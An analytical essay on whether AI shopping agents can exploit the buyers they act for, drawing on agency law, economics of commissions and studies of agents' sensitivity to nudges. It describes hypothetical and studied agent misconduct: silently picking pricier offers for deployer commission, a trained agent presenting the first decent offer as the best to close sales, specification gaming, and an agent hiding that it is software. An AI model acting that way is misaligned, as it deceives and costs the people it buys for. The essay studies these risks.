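# Can a software agent exploit the person it buys and sells for? The principal-agent problem in automated commerce

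## Principals, agents and software that trades for people

The principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act for it. The agent may have interests of its own and usually knows more than the principal about what it is doing. Homeowners face this problem with their brokers, and shareholders face it with their managers. People and firms now face it with software too, because they let programs search for goods, choose among offers, bargain and pay. Whether such a program can exploit the person it buys for depends partly on what kind of agent it is, and economists, lawyers and computer scientists use the word "agent" to mean different things.

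### Three meanings of "agent"

The standard economic definition of an agency relationship comes from Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976), an article on why managers do not run companies quite as the owners would. They define it as a contract under which one or more people (the principals) engage another person (the agent) to perform a service on their behalf and give that person some authority to make decisions. If both sides pursue their own advantage, there is good reason to expect that the agent will not always act in the principal's best interests. Jensen and Meckling saw the same problem outside companies, in universities, unions, government offices, the performing arts and the real estate market.

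Lawyers use a narrower definition. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, defines agency as the fiduciary relationship that arises when a principal and an agent both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. "Fiduciary" means that the agent must put the principal's interests ahead of its own in everything the relationship covers. The agent owes duties of loyalty and care, and must stay within the authority the principal has granted. The definition therefore requires someone on the agent's side who can consent and owe duties.

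Computer scientists require much less of an agent, and a robot vacuum cleaner qualifies. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), by a computer scientist and a law professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, defines an AI agent as an artificial entity that acts on an objective function (a measure of success) to change the state of its environment. The program observes its surroundings, selects an action, carries it out and repeats the cycle. *Spirits in a Material World* (Kerr, 1999), an early legal study of automated trading, identifies autonomy as the mark of such programs, meaning that they work without oversight or intervention.

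Consider a program that watches the price of a television and orders it once the price drops below a set figure. A computer scientist would call the program an agent because it reads the market and acts on it, but a lawyer would not, because it never consented to anything and, as Kerr points out, is not a legal person. Kleinberger (2011) states in a law textbook that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. According to Powell, the Restatement treats programs as mere instrumentalities of the people who use them, which puts the price-watching program in the same class as a telephone. Desai and Riedl (2026) add a practical reason in a law-review article, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. Agency law disciplines human agents with lost pay, liability and damages, which do not deter software.

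An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, disputes the exclusion. It proposes that the law treat suitably sophisticated programs as legal agents, arguing that this would protect both the people who employ them and the people who deal with them. Courts could then draw on a large and well-developed body of law. Desai and Riedl expect the change to weaken protection, because a company could name its program as the responsible party. Air Canada tried this after its chatbot wrongly told a customer in 2022 that a discount was available. The airline suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected the argument. Desai and Riedl's concern seems more serious for a buyer who has lost money, because if only a program with no assets is liable, the buyer has no one to recover it from.

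Jensen and Meckling also define the agent as "another person", and a program has no income to maximise. But someone who uses a shopping agent also deals with the company that offers it, usually under that company's terms of service, and the company has an income and influences how the program chooses. The economic problem therefore remains, between the buyer and the firms behind the program. The shared word "agent" can still mislead, and *AI agent agency* warns that the legal analogy may lead consumers to assume that an AI agent owes them loyalty, as a human agent would.

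### Agency costs in a house sale

Jensen and Meckling divide the cost of relying on an agent into monitoring costs, bonding costs and residual loss. In an invented example, a woman selling her house pays 600 dollars for an independent valuation so that she can judge her broker's advice on price, which is a monitoring cost. The broker spends 400 dollars on an insurance policy that would compensate her if he mishandled the sale. This is a bonding cost, money the agent spends to guarantee his own conduct. The house then sells for 395,000 dollars, although a broker who thought only of her interest would have held out for a buyer at 400,000. The 5,000 dollar difference is the residual loss, which brings the total agency costs to 6,000 dollars.

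The valuation and the insurance each have an invoice, but the owner can work out the 5,000-dollar loss only if she learns that a better buyer existed. It would not make sense for her to eliminate the loss at any price, since another 1,000 dollars of checking is worth it only if it adds more than 1,000 dollars to the sale. Jensen and Meckling therefore expect some residual loss to remain in most agency relationships, even after sensible monitoring and bonding.

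Monitoring, as they use the term, includes rules that the principal sets in advance, such as a budget. *Relationships between Principal and Agent*, a chapter of an open law textbook, describes a seller named Sam who tells his broker, Alberta, that the price must be at least 150,000 dollars. She may look for a buyer but has no authority to sign the contract. The minimum protects Sam against a sale at 140,000 dollars, but it would not help him if Alberta brought him a buyer at 160,000 and let one at 170,000 walk away. A spending limit for a shopping program has the same weakness, because it caps what the buyer can lose but doesn't show whether the program overpaid within the limit.

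### Software that buys and sells

The MIT Media Laboratory began to build electronic marketplaces for software agents in 1994. *Agent-mediated Electronic Commerce*, by Moukas, Guttman and Maes, describes the results. In Kasbah, the laboratory's first system, a seller created a selling agent and gave it a deadline, a desired price and a lowest acceptable price. The agent contacted buying agents and opened at the desired price. If nobody accepted, it lowered the price over time, coming close to the minimum by the deadline. The seller could see which agents it had dealt with and what they had offered, and could change the limits at any time.

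The laboratory tested Kasbah on 30 October 1996 with 171 visitors to a symposium, many of them without technical training. Each received three objects and 50 units of play money, and a bottle of wine cost 70 units at the end of the day. Visitors set up their agents at 20 kiosks, and a pager told them when a deal had gone through. Around midday someone spread a rumour that everybody would get a free watch. People rushed to change the prices of their watch-buying agents, and the price of watches collapsed, then recovered when the rumour proved false. The agents did the bargaining, but their owners still judged what the goods were worth. Participants interviewed afterwards indicated that trust would limit such agents more than the state of artificial intelligence would, and Moukas and colleagues concluded that users must be able to understand and control an agent's behaviour easily.

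About halfway through the day of the trial, agents that seemed unlikely to make a deal began to page their owners with advice. A visitor whose maximum offer for a box of chocolates was 20 percent below the average price might get a tip to raise it. This was merely helpful because the trial used play money. If the company behind the agent earned a share of each sale, the buyer would have reason to ask whether the tip was meant to help the buyer or the company.

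Other programs of the period only compared prices. BargainFinder collected prices from online CD shops, and a third of the shops blocked its requests because they did not want to compete on price alone. Jango, a later program, got around the blocking by sending requests from each customer's own browser, so that they looked like visits from ordinary shoppers. The Media Laboratory's Tete-a-Tete addressed the merchants' complaint by having agents negotiate over other features besides price. By 2007, when Fasli reviewed the field in *On agent technology for e-commerce*, shopping programs had fallen short of analysts' predictions. Fasli noted in a footnote that the remaining comparison sites, such as DealTime and MySimon, did not give impartial advice because they collated catalogues from vendors who paid for a listing.

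Software also acts for people in investing and advertising. An automated investment adviser takes a client's goals and tolerance for risk, selects a portfolio and adjusts it without asking each time. An advertising-buying tool takes a budget and a target audience and bids for advertising space. Desai and Riedl count automated stock trading and bid management among the software agents already in use. They stress that such programs work within fixed constraints, often inside a single business or over protocols that both sides have agreed on, and that their possible responses are finite, even if there are too many to test in full.

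Language models loosen those bounds. A language model is a program trained on text that reads instructions and produces answers or actions. Its output can be any text, so an agent built on one has no obvious limit on the actions it can take. It also accepts instructions that a Kasbah kiosk had no field for. *How agentic AI is changing who influences online shopping decisions*, a July 2026 article by Shivam in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, gives the example of a customer who asks an agent to find the best 55-inch television under 60,000 rupees, buy it once the price falls below 55,000, use the card that earns cashback and arrange weekend delivery. These instructions leave the agent to decide what "best" means and which shops to check.

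OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, can already operate a computer and carry out tasks such as planning a family breakfast and buying the ingredients. Through its Universal Commerce Protocol, Agentic Payments Protocol and Universal Cart, Google aims to let AI agents find products, watch prices and complete purchases across retailers, while the merchant stays the seller of record. Use lags behind these plans. Shivam reports a 2026 survey by the market-research firm IDC in which 84.7 percent of consumers were willing to use a digital assistant or chatbot while shopping, but only 30.7 percent used AI tools such as ChatGPT to discover or research products. Consumers were even more cautious about letting AI complete the transaction.

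The old dispute over shopping agents' access to online stores has also returned. In March 2026 a court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser had been shopping on Amazon for its users while hiding that it was software. Jango had hid itself in much the same way in the 1990s. An agent can choose only among the offers it can reach, and the buyer may not know which offers those are.

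### The parties behind one purchase

A buyer who types one sentence into a shopping agent sets at least six parties in motion.

| Party | Part in the purchase | What it can influence |
|---|---|---|
| User | Gives the instruction and pays | The task and the spending limit |
| Deployer | Offers the agent and writes its standing instructions | Which sellers the agent favours, and what the user sees |
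| Model developer | Trains the language model | The model's general habits and values |
| Marketplace | Lists the offers, and admits or blocks agents | Which offers the agent can find |
| Seller | Sets the price and supplies the goods | The price and the product description |
| Payment firm | Checks that the buyer can pay and moves the money | Whether the payment goes through, and sometimes whether it stands |

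One company may fill several of these roles. Amazon runs a marketplace, sells goods on it, and offers an AI shopping agent called Rufus. Human agency also involves sub-agents and go-betweens, but the law breaks such a chain into pairs, each with one principal and one agent. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that this does not work for AI agents, because trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users all shape the behaviour of the same model, leaving no single party to which it could be loyal.

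The parties' instructions do not carry equal weight, either. A deployer normally adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with the user's request and that the user normally does not see. Riedl and Desai examined the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. As they read it, a model should follow the deploying platform first, then the developer, and then the user. There are good reasons for this ranking, since it lets a company make its model refuse harmful requests however hard a user insists, but in a purchase it puts the buyer's instructions third.

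Whether that is a problem depends on whom the agent works for. According to the same document, a shop's assistant can acceptably decline a customer's request for a competitor's product and offer to describe the shop's own similar products. Customers expect this from a salesperson. Riedl and Desai object to the same conduct by an agent that a platform offers to help the user shop, if hidden instructions limit the user's choices even when a lower price is available.

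### A purchase at 450 dollars

An example slightly adapted from Riedl and Desai shows what can go wrong. A buyer tells a shopping agent to get a certain item for less than 500 dollars. Two sellers offer it on otherwise equal terms, one at 425 dollars and the other at 450. The agent buys at 450. The buyer gets the right item for 50 dollars less than the limit and may never find out that the agent could have saved another 25. In the terms used for the house sale, those 25 dollars are a residual loss.

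The ordinary safeguards of online trade do not catch this kind of exploitation. A payment firm will stop a purchase that exceeds the buyer's credit, and it can often reverse one if the buyer believes the agent went beyond its authority. Here, though, the agent bought what the buyer asked for at a price the buyer had allowed.

In the original example, the agent chose the more expensive offer because the company behind it had a deal with the seller. Riedl and Desai also describe a variant about a phonograph, in which the more expensive seller has publicly committed to ending animal cruelty and the model's training has given it a preference for such sellers. No one takes a payment in that case, but the buyer still pays more. The buyer's receipt would look the same in both cases, and also if the cheaper seller had blocked the agent or the agent had made a mistake, like the shopping bot that paid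 $31.43, including fees and taxes, for a dozen eggs.

In two of Riedl and Desai's examples, human agents stay within their budgets but use their discretion very differently. An assistant with up to 100 dollars to spend on an urgent delivery chooses a 95-dollar courier over the 75-dollar postal service because the post has been unreliable lately. That is probably a reasonable use of discretion, although it costs the principal 20 dollars more. Another agent, sent to buy 100 widgets for 10,000 dollars, finds them for 9,000, bills the principal for 10,000 and keeps the difference, which the duty of loyalty forbids.

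Exploitation here means that someone used the buyer's trust for gain, at the buyer's expense and against the buyer's instructions. The price alone does not show whether the purchase at 450 dollars fits that definition. We would need to know whether the agent ever found the offer at 425 dollars and whether, in a real case, the two offers matched on delivery, returns and the reliability of the seller. It would also matter whether "less than 500 dollars" meant "as cheaply as possible", and what standing instructions the deployer had given about sellers. Finally, we would need to know who, if anyone, received money because of the agent's choice, and whether the buyer knew of the arrangement beforehand.

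## What counts as exploitation, and whether software can commit it

The buyer who paid 450 dollars for something on sale at 425 may have overpaid because of disloyalty, a blocked website or a simple error. Only some of these amount to exploitation, and philosophers have worked hard to say which.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001, revised 2022) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them, or using their vulnerability for one's own benefit. The word also has a neutral sense, as when a chess player exploits a gap in the opponent's defence. *Exploitation, Solidarity, and Dignity*, a paper on exploitation at work, makes the same distinction between extracting a benefit from some source and wrongfully taking advantage of a person. Wood (1995), in an article also titled *Exploitation*, argues that exploitation is not unjust by definition. For Wood,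 it means making use of a person, or of her abilities, by taking advantage of a vulnerability, which we usually think is shameful to do and degrading to suffer.

A buyer who delegates a choice to an agent becomes vulnerable because she usually cannot watch the agent make it. Software that buys for her takes unfair advantage of her when four conditions hold.

### Four conditions

1. Discretion: the agent could have chosen differently within the limits the principal set.
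2. Gain: someone other than the principal gains from the choice, and that gain helps to explain why the agent made it.
3. Loss: the principal does worse than she would have done if the agent had used its mandate (what she authorised it to do) faithfully.
4. No informed acceptance: the principal did not knowingly agree to this use of the agent's discretion.

A program that orders one named item from one named shop has no discretion. If the shop charges double, the buyer may have a claim against the shop, but nobody has abused any discretion she gave the program.

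The gain condition separates exploitation from other wrongs. An employer who refuses to hire someone because of her race wrongs her, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it would be odd to say that he exploits her, because he gains nothing from it. The gain doesn't have to last. A deployer that collects a 15-dollar commission for sending a buyer to the more expensive seller has exploited her even if it later spends 40 dollars dealing with her complaint. The gain must also help explain the choice. Some seller benefits whenever a buyer overpays, so without this requirement every bad purchase would count as exploitation.

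Whether the buyer has lost anything depends on what we compare the purchase with. Suppose the item is worth 500 dollars to her. If she pays 450 dollars, she is 50 dollars better off than if she had bought nothing, but 25 dollars worse off than if the agent had taken the cheaper offer. The Encyclopedia makes the same two comparisons for a hiker lost in the desert who pays 1,000 dollars for a bottle of water. She is better off than she would be without the water, but worse off than she would be under a fair deal.

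Philosophers then have to say what a fair deal would have been, which is difficult. An equal split of the benefit doesn't work as a test of fairness. If the hiker values her life at a million dollars, she receives 99.9 percent of the benefit from the trade, yet nobody thinks she is exploiting the man with the water. Delegation avoids much of this difficulty because the agent is supposed to choose for the buyer. We can compare what the buyer got with what a faithful agent would have got her, without a general theory of fair prices.

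A bad choice is easy to identify when two offers differ only in price. An instruction to buy "the best television" leaves a range of choices that a faithful agent might make. A biased agent could stay within that range every time, so a single purchase proves little. If it settled each close call in favour of sellers who pay its deployer, it might cost the buyer nothing on one purchase and ten dollars on the next. The loss would show only when many of its purchases were compared with those of an agent that settled close calls for the buyer's benefit. If the favoured offers were always as good as the others, the agent would be steering the buyer, meaning that it moved her towards an option because that option pays someone else, but it would not be exploiting her.

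### Mistakes, fees and refusals

Suppose the agent misreads a web page and misses the 425-dollar offer. The buyer pays 25 dollars more than necessary, and the more expensive seller makes the sale. The agent would have made the same error if nobody had stood to gain from it, so the gain condition fails and nobody has exploited the buyer. The buyer can complain that the agent was careless, but that is a different complaint from disloyalty.

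The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether someone can exploit another person by mistake. A software mistake can become exploitation later. Suppose the deployer's engineers discover the mistake, notice that it raises the company's commission income, and decide to leave it alone. From then on, the mistake persists because the company gains from it, and the deployer is exploiting its customers.

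A disclosed fee fails a different condition, because the buyer has accepted it. If the deployer charges ten dollars for each purchase and tells her beforehand, she pays 435 dollars for the cheaper item, and the fee is an ordinary price for a service. Commissions from sellers are harder to judge. A buyer who reads in the terms of service that the company "may receive payments from partners" learns that commissions exist, but not that the agent will pass over an offer at 425 dollars to earn one, so she can hardly have accepted that.

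A deal can be unfair even when the buyer fully understands it. The hiker knows exactly what she is paying for the water, and most people would still say the seller exploits her. Similarly, a buyer might knowingly accept a biased agent because every agent on the market has the same bias. She may then have a fair complaint against the companies that offer such terms, but the agent has not betrayed her trust, since it does what she agreed to.

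Suppose a restaurant owner tells her agent to buy 200 fake five-star reviews, and the agent refuses and tells her so. She doesn't get what she asked for, and the deployer may gain by staying out of trouble. But the case doesn't meet the loss condition, because she was never entitled to help in deceiving her customers, and a faithful agent can refuse some instructions. She also keeps her money and knows the agent didn't buy the reviews.

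In Riedl and Desai's phonograph example, by contrast, the agent silently paid more to buy from a seller opposed to animal cruelty. The buyer was free to prefer the cheaper seller, so she did lose. Whether anyone exploited her depends on how the model acquired its preference. The Encyclopedia quotes a definition by the philosopher Allen Buchanan that covers using a person for one's own ends as well as for one's own advantage. A developer that deliberately trained its model to favour such sellers would be using its customers' money for its own cause, even if the cause was admirable. If the preference emerged from training without anyone choosing it, the case looks more like a mistake.

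### Sellers who work on the agent

A seller who cannot pay the deployer can still try to influence the agent through the shop page. One way is a nudge, a change in how options appear that shifts people's choices without removing any option. In *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, Cherep and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a game psychologists designed for people and found the models far more responsive to nudges than humans were. The nudges moved the models towards both better and worse results.

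In the game, a player chooses one of several baskets of prizes and can spend points to look at some of the contents first. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) report results for eight models in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, an earlier version of the study. In one variant, the game began by suggesting a random basket and truthfully revealing its largest holding. People took the suggestion 37 percent of the time, while the models took it 62 to 99 percent of the time, depending on the model. When the suggestion came after the first choice, models sometimes switched to a worse basket. When another variant marked the basket with the most prizes as the default, the average score of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rose from 143 points to 180, and the human average rose from 161 to 175.

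Those models are now old. According to the 2026 article, recent models trained to reason at length sometimes respond to nudges no more than people do, but inconsistently and with a substantial amount of computing.

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had 17 models compare two product pages in a mock online shop and put the better product in the cart. They inserted a line under one product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a claim that Wirecutter, a product-review site, had made it a top pick. Averaged over ten such lines, the insertion raised the chance of choosing that product by 37 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 31 for GPT-4o, compared with about 10 for the 30 human participants. Some models hardly responded, including Llama 4 Maverick, at 1.4 points. When the two products had the same rating and price, the effect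 rose to 56 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 62 for GPT-4o.

The results with equal prices and ratings are weaker evidence of exploitation than they seem. When two products are otherwise equal, an agent has little except the label to go on, and a true "best seller" label is a reasonable tie-breaker. The agents also followed instructions about labels. When Cherep and colleagues told the models that the user did not trust expert recommendations, the effect of such labels nearly disappeared.

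But suppose a seller puts a false "top pick" label on the 450-dollar offer and the agent takes it for that reason. All four conditions hold, and the seller is the exploiter because it used the agent's weakness to get the buyer's money. The developer and the deployer gained nothing from the sale and were at most careless. If the same label had been on the 425-dollar offer, the seller would have deceived the agent without costing the buyer anything, so the loss condition would fail.

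A seller might profit even from an agent that chooses well, because the agent needs information about its user to be useful and may reveal that information. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), a language model shopped for wireless headphones on behalf of invented customers by talking with a second model that played the seller. In half of the 720 conversations, the buying agent received a description of a person, such as a graduate student on a tight budget or a serious audiophile. The researchers had privately assigned each description a maximum price between 50 and 500 dollars. In the other half, the agent received a budget figure and instructions to keep it secret. The model then reread each conversation in a separate role and estimated the most the customer would pay.

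The average estimate rose by a dollar for every extra dollar of assigned price when the agent had a description to work from, but by only 21 cents with the secret budgets. The estimates for described customers were off by 48 dollars on average, and 58 percent of them fell within 25 percent of the assigned price. Alavi and Nozari then had the model delete every mention of the customer's job, hobbies, possessions and finances from the conversations. The estimates still rose by 93 cents per dollar, because the agent's questions and its reactions to prices were enough. But the estimates depended heavily on the prices the seller quoted. Without dollar amounts, the estimating model still ranked the customers correctly, but it estimated 1,390 dollars for the audiophile instead of 500.

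Alavi and Nozari's paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its experiment was artificial. Claude Haiku 4.5 played every role, and the researchers assigned the maximum prices to stock characters, so the experiment did not measure any real person's willingness to pay. The selling agent had instructions to be honest and not to push expensive products, and its list prices were fixed. The experiment shows what a seller could learn about a customer, but no customer paid more as a result, so the loss condition is not met and no exploitation occurred.

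Suppose, though, that a seller uses such an estimate to quote a travelling consultant 190 dollars for headphones that it sells to everyone else for 150. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a similar case that John Locke discussed in the seventeenth century. Locke thought a merchant could fairly charge more for corn in a port close to famine, because that was the going rate there, but would act unjustly if he charged the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that usually sells for 100. The consultant is not in distress, but he too pays above the going rate only because the seller has learned how much he will pay. By Locke's standard, the seller mildly exploits him.

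The agent does not exploit the consultant, because nobody on its side gains. Alavi and Nozari argue that it hasn't even failed him, since he supplied the description so that the agent would act on it. That seems too generous. A human broker who let the other side see how much his client could afford would be doing his job badly, and a client might reasonably expect the same discretion from software. Alavi and Nozari also claim that no instruction to the agent can stop the leak, but they never told the agents that had descriptions to hide anything, so their experiment doesn't settle the question.

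### The case that software cannot exploit

In all these examples, any exploiter was a person or a company. A sceptic could argue that this must always be so. To exploit someone is to take advantage of them for one's own benefit, so an exploiter needs interests of its own. Software has no interests, so it cannot exploit anyone.

Both premises have respectable support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers agree that an exploiter must benefit at the victim's expense. The Encyclopedia adds that a social system can leave one group vulnerable and let another profit from that vulnerability, but it is less plausible that the system itself gains anything. For the premise about software, the sceptic can cite LaCroix (2026), who observes in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that people bring their own values to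 any dealing with each other, whereas an artificial agent has no inherent values, only objectives that people have programmed.

Even if the sceptic is right that software cannot exploit anyone, someone can still exploit the buyer through it. If the deployer gives the agent standing instructions to prefer sellers who pay commission, the deployer is exploiting the buyer to serve its own interest. The software needs no interests of its own for this, just as a rigged set of scales needs none.

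People without special training sometimes reason in the same way. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) gave participants a story in which an AI talks someone into a coin-toss game, wins three times in a row and coyly remarks that it would never cheat. Twenty participants, or 71 percent, judged that the AI had behaved badly. But some blamed programmers who were after money.

A more direct challenge is that a trained objective can function as an interest. Developers train a model by adjusting it until its behaviour scores well on some measure. The measure is a proxy for what they want, and according to LaCroix, the model cannot distinguish the proxy from the task it stands for. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects cases in which trained systems reached high scores in ways nobody had planned. In one, they used bugs in a simulated physics engine to "surf" on boxes. The paper reports that this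 happens in many branches of AI.

A shopping agent trained to maximise the share of conversations that end in a purchase might learn to stop searching early and present the first decent offer as the best one available, because a longer search gives customers time to change their minds. A buyer could then pay 25 dollars too much, even though nobody asked the agent to behave this way. The training target would explain the agent's behaviour much as a commission would explain a human broker's.

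This reply supports the claim that the software exploits the buyer, at least in the neutral sense. A chess program exploits a gap in its opponent's defence even though winning does it no good. Wood's account allows the same description of the agent, because it requires only that someone make use of a vulnerability. The moral sense is harder to apply, because a high score is not good for a program in the way that 15 dollars is good for a broker, and the scoring usually ends before the customer arrives. So training gives the agent something like an aim, but no benefit. Buchanan's phrase "one's own ends" might cover an aim alone. But calling someone an exploiter in the moral sense is an accusation, and only the companies behind the agent can respond to it, by returning the money or changing the training.

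This distinction may not matter to the buyer, since she loses 25 dollars whether a company planned the loss, training produced it or nobody noticed it. She has good reason to want protection that doesn't depend on proving intent. But her loss alone does not establish exploitation, for the same reason that the discriminating employer is not an exploiter.

Her complaint does show that exploitation can happen without intent. The Encyclopedia gives the example of a period when many American women became schoolteachers because other professions were closed to them. Society gained highly qualified teachers, and the discrimination may have been exploitative even if nobody meant it to be. A deployer could do something similar by testing several versions of its agent and keeping the one that earns the most. If that version favours sellers who pay commission, the bias is there because it earns more,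 although nobody designed it. The deployer has then exploited its customers through the software without intending to. If no one gains, the argument from the buyer's loss supports neither claim.

### Why the principal-agent problem is wider

If exploitation requires someone to gain at the buyer's expense, the two parties' interests must conflict, at least over that purchase. The principal-agent problem may not require such a conflict. LaCroix argues that in the human cases economists study, conflicting incentives are "neither necessary nor sufficient" to produce the problem.

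Conflicting interests are neither sufficient nor necessary for an agent to serve a buyer badly. Good information can neutralise a conflict. A buyer who could see every offer her agent saw might agree to pay it only when it bought the cheapest suitable one. The agent would then serve her well even if its own goals favoured someone else. An agent whose goals match the buyer's can still serve her badly if it lacks information. For example, it might choose slow delivery to save her 25 dollars because it has no record that she needs the item by Friday.

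The claim that conflict is unnecessary depends on how broadly one defines "agency problem". Jensen and Meckling expected trouble between principals and agents because each side pursues its own advantage, so by their standard the late delivery is a misunderstanding rather than an agency problem. LaCroix also limits the claim to dealings between people. He argues that with artificial agents, a wrong objective can create the problem, because nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly.

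The late delivery is not exploitation on either usage. The buyer lost something without agreeing to it, but nobody's gain explains the agent's choice. A principal-agent problem can arise from ignorance alone, while exploitation also requires that someone's gain shaped the decision. The two therefore need different remedies. Asking about deadlines before ordering would have prevented the late delivery, but it would not help a buyer whose agent favours the seller that pays its deployer.

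## The agent's incentives: who gains when the client does worse

A commission is the most obvious reason for an agent to favour one seller over another. Suppose the seller charging 450 dollars pays the agent's deployer 1.5 percent of every sale the agent brings in, while the seller charging 425 dollars pays nothing. If the agent chooses the more expensive offer, its deployer earns 6.75 dollars and the buyer pays 25 dollars more.

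### When steering pays

The buyer and the deployer together lose 18.25 dollars by this choice. Whether the sellers gain as much depends on their costs. If both sellers can get the item for 405 dollars, the cheaper one loses a 20-dollar profit and the more expensive one makes 38.25 dollars after commission. Gains and losses are then 45 dollars each, so the steering only transfers money. But if the more expensive seller charges more because it is inefficient and pays 430 dollars for the item, it makes only 13.25 dollars. Gains are then 20 dollars and losses 45, so 25 dollars of value are lost. The deployer collects 6.75 dollars in both cases, so it can profit from steering even when steering destroys value.

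In principle, the buyer could outbid the seller. If she paid the deployer ten dollars to choose the cheaper offer, she would spend 435 dollars instead of 450, and the deployer would earn 3.25 dollars more than the commission. She could make that bargain only if she knew about the commission and could check that the agent chose the cheaper offer.

Most deployers have some reason to care about a customer's loss. She might complain or take her business elsewhere, and the people who run the company may simply not want to cheat her. Let k stand for the amount the deployer would give up to spare the buyer one dollar of loss. Steering then pays when

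extra commission > k × the client's loss.

Here the condition is 6.75 > 25k, so the deployer steers if k is below 0.27. A company that values its customer's dollar at 30 cents would take the cheaper offer, and one that values it at 20 cents would not.

The result changes a great deal if both sellers pay 1.5 percent. The cheaper sale would then earn the deployer about 6.38 dollars, and the more expensive one only 37.5 cents more. The deployer would steer only if k were below the commission rate, 0.015. A uniform percentage therefore gives the agent only a slight incentive to favour expensive goods, but the incentive becomes strong when some sellers pay much more commission than others.

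### Shopify's promoted placements

Shopify, whose software runs online stores for many merchants, moved from a uniform commission to unequal ones during 2026. AI agents can search its Global Catalog, which lists products from different stores. According to *Earn with promoted placements*, Shopify's documentation for companies that build these agents, a developer that joins the programme earns a base rate of 0.3 percent when a buyer it refers purchases an eligible product. A merchant can raise this rate through Shop Campaigns, Shopify's paid promotion programme. The agent receives the total rate along with the product, such as 1.5 percent in the documentation's example.

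The developer earns the added commission only if the product is in an active campaign in the United States and priced in US dollars, and the buyer completes the purchase in Shop, Shopify's own app and website. If the agent sends the buyer to the merchant's store, or places the order itself through Shopify's cart and checkout interfaces, the developer gets only the base rate. The developer earns commission on every eligible item in the order, including items the buyer did not click on, but Shopify takes it back if the buyer returns the goods.

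In July 2026, Shopify still paid every developer the same 0.3 percent on every product and pointed out that they didn't need to compare rates when deciding what to promote. At that rate, a developer would earn 7.5 cents more from the 450-dollar sale than from the 425-dollar sale. If the merchant's extra commission now brings the total on the more expensive product to 1.5 percent, and the cheaper one pays only the base rate, the difference is almost 5.50 dollars. Products from merchants outside Shopify earn the developer nothing, so if the cheaper seller is one of them, the difference is 6.75 dollars. The extra commission doesn't apply when an agent completes the checkout itself, so that agent has much less reason to steer the buyer than one that hands the buyer over to Shop.

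Shopify tells developers to label promoted products and to make the paid relationship clear before buyers act on a result, but lets them choose the wording and position of the notice. Its documentation has no rule on whether the model may use the commission rate when choosing products. Search Engine Journal (2026), which examined the programme in late October, noted that Shopify also doesn't say in the documentation whether a larger commission moves a product up the list, or name any developer that has joined. The programme is an invitation-only preview, and outsiders see only ordinary results. The incentive is documented, but there is no public evidence yet of an agent acting on it.

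Taking the commission back after a return gives the developer a reason to care whether the product suits the buyer. But it gives the developer little reason to seek a lower price, because a buyer who receives the right item for less than her limit has no reason to send it back.

### Paid advice among humans

Economists worked out the effects of such payments on human advisers well before shopping agents existed. Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, model a customer who must choose between two products, A and B, such as two investment plans. She cannot tell which suits her. An adviser is better informed, and each product's maker offers him a commission if she buys it. He also gains the equivalent of w dollars when she buys the suitable product, perhaps because he avoids a fine, keeps his licence or cares about her.

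Suppose the adviser thinks that A is the right product with probability q. Recommending A instead of B changes his commission by fA − fB, the difference between what the two makers pay. It also changes the chance that she gets the right product from 1 − q to q, which costs him w(1 − 2q) if B is the likelier match. He therefore recommends A when

fA − fB ≥ w(1 − 2q).

If w is 20 dollars and A pays 5 dollars more in commission, the adviser recommends A whenever it has at least a 37.5 percent chance of suiting the customer better. Some customers will therefore get A even though B had a 60 percent chance of being the better choice. If w is only 5 dollars, he recommends A to everyone. As in the earlier condition, he compares the extra commission with a weighted loss to the client, but that loss is now uncertain.

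In the model, when both makers have the same costs, they bid equally for the adviser's favour and their commissions cancel out. The advice is then as good as it would be without commissions, however little the adviser cares about the customer. When one maker can produce more cheaply, it has a larger margin to bid with, and its higher commission moves some customers towards the product that costs less to make, which is efficient up to a point. Disclosing commissions lowers all of them, but the lower-cost maker's falls by more. Inderst and Ottaviani conclude that disclosure helps when advisers care little about suitability and can do harm when they care a lot.

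This is a real argument against treating every commission as a bribe. But "efficient" in the model means that the customer's benefit minus the cost of production is as large as possible. She doesn't keep the gain, because each maker charges her the full amount its product is worth to her on average, given the advice. The model also assumes that she can work out how commissions affect the recommendation and trust it accordingly. A buyer who lets an agent purchase for her without checking its choices is in a weaker position.

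In *Paying for prominence*, Armstrong and Zhou (2011) analyse a market where a salesman pushes whichever product earns him the largest commission, and customers who don't know better end up with the more expensive one. They compare this with a price-comparison website where sellers advertise their prices and consumers look at the cheapest product first, so sellers compete to be seen first by cutting prices. A shopping agent could work either way, depending on whether sellers reach the top of its list by cutting their prices or by paying its deployer more.

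### Agents that belong to the shop

A deployer that owns the shop doesn't need a commission, because it already profits from what the buyer spends. Hagiu and Jullien (2007), in *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?*, asked why so many businesses that help people find things also make the search longer. Supermarkets, for example, put bread and milk at the back, and shopping malls make people cross the floor to get from one escalator to the next. In their model, each consumer strongly prefers one of two stores. The intermediary knows which one, and it earns money whenever she visits either. If it sends her to the wrong store first, she will usually go on to the right one, and it earns from two visits instead of one.

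Diversion is limited because people who expect to waste their time stay away. Suppose an intermediary earns two dollars per visit and has 100 potential customers. If it sends them straight to the right store, each makes one visit and it earns 200 dollars. If it sends everyone to another store first and 40 of them stop coming, the other 60 make two visits each and it earns 240 dollars. Once half of the customers leave, diversion earns no more than sending everyone straight to the right store.

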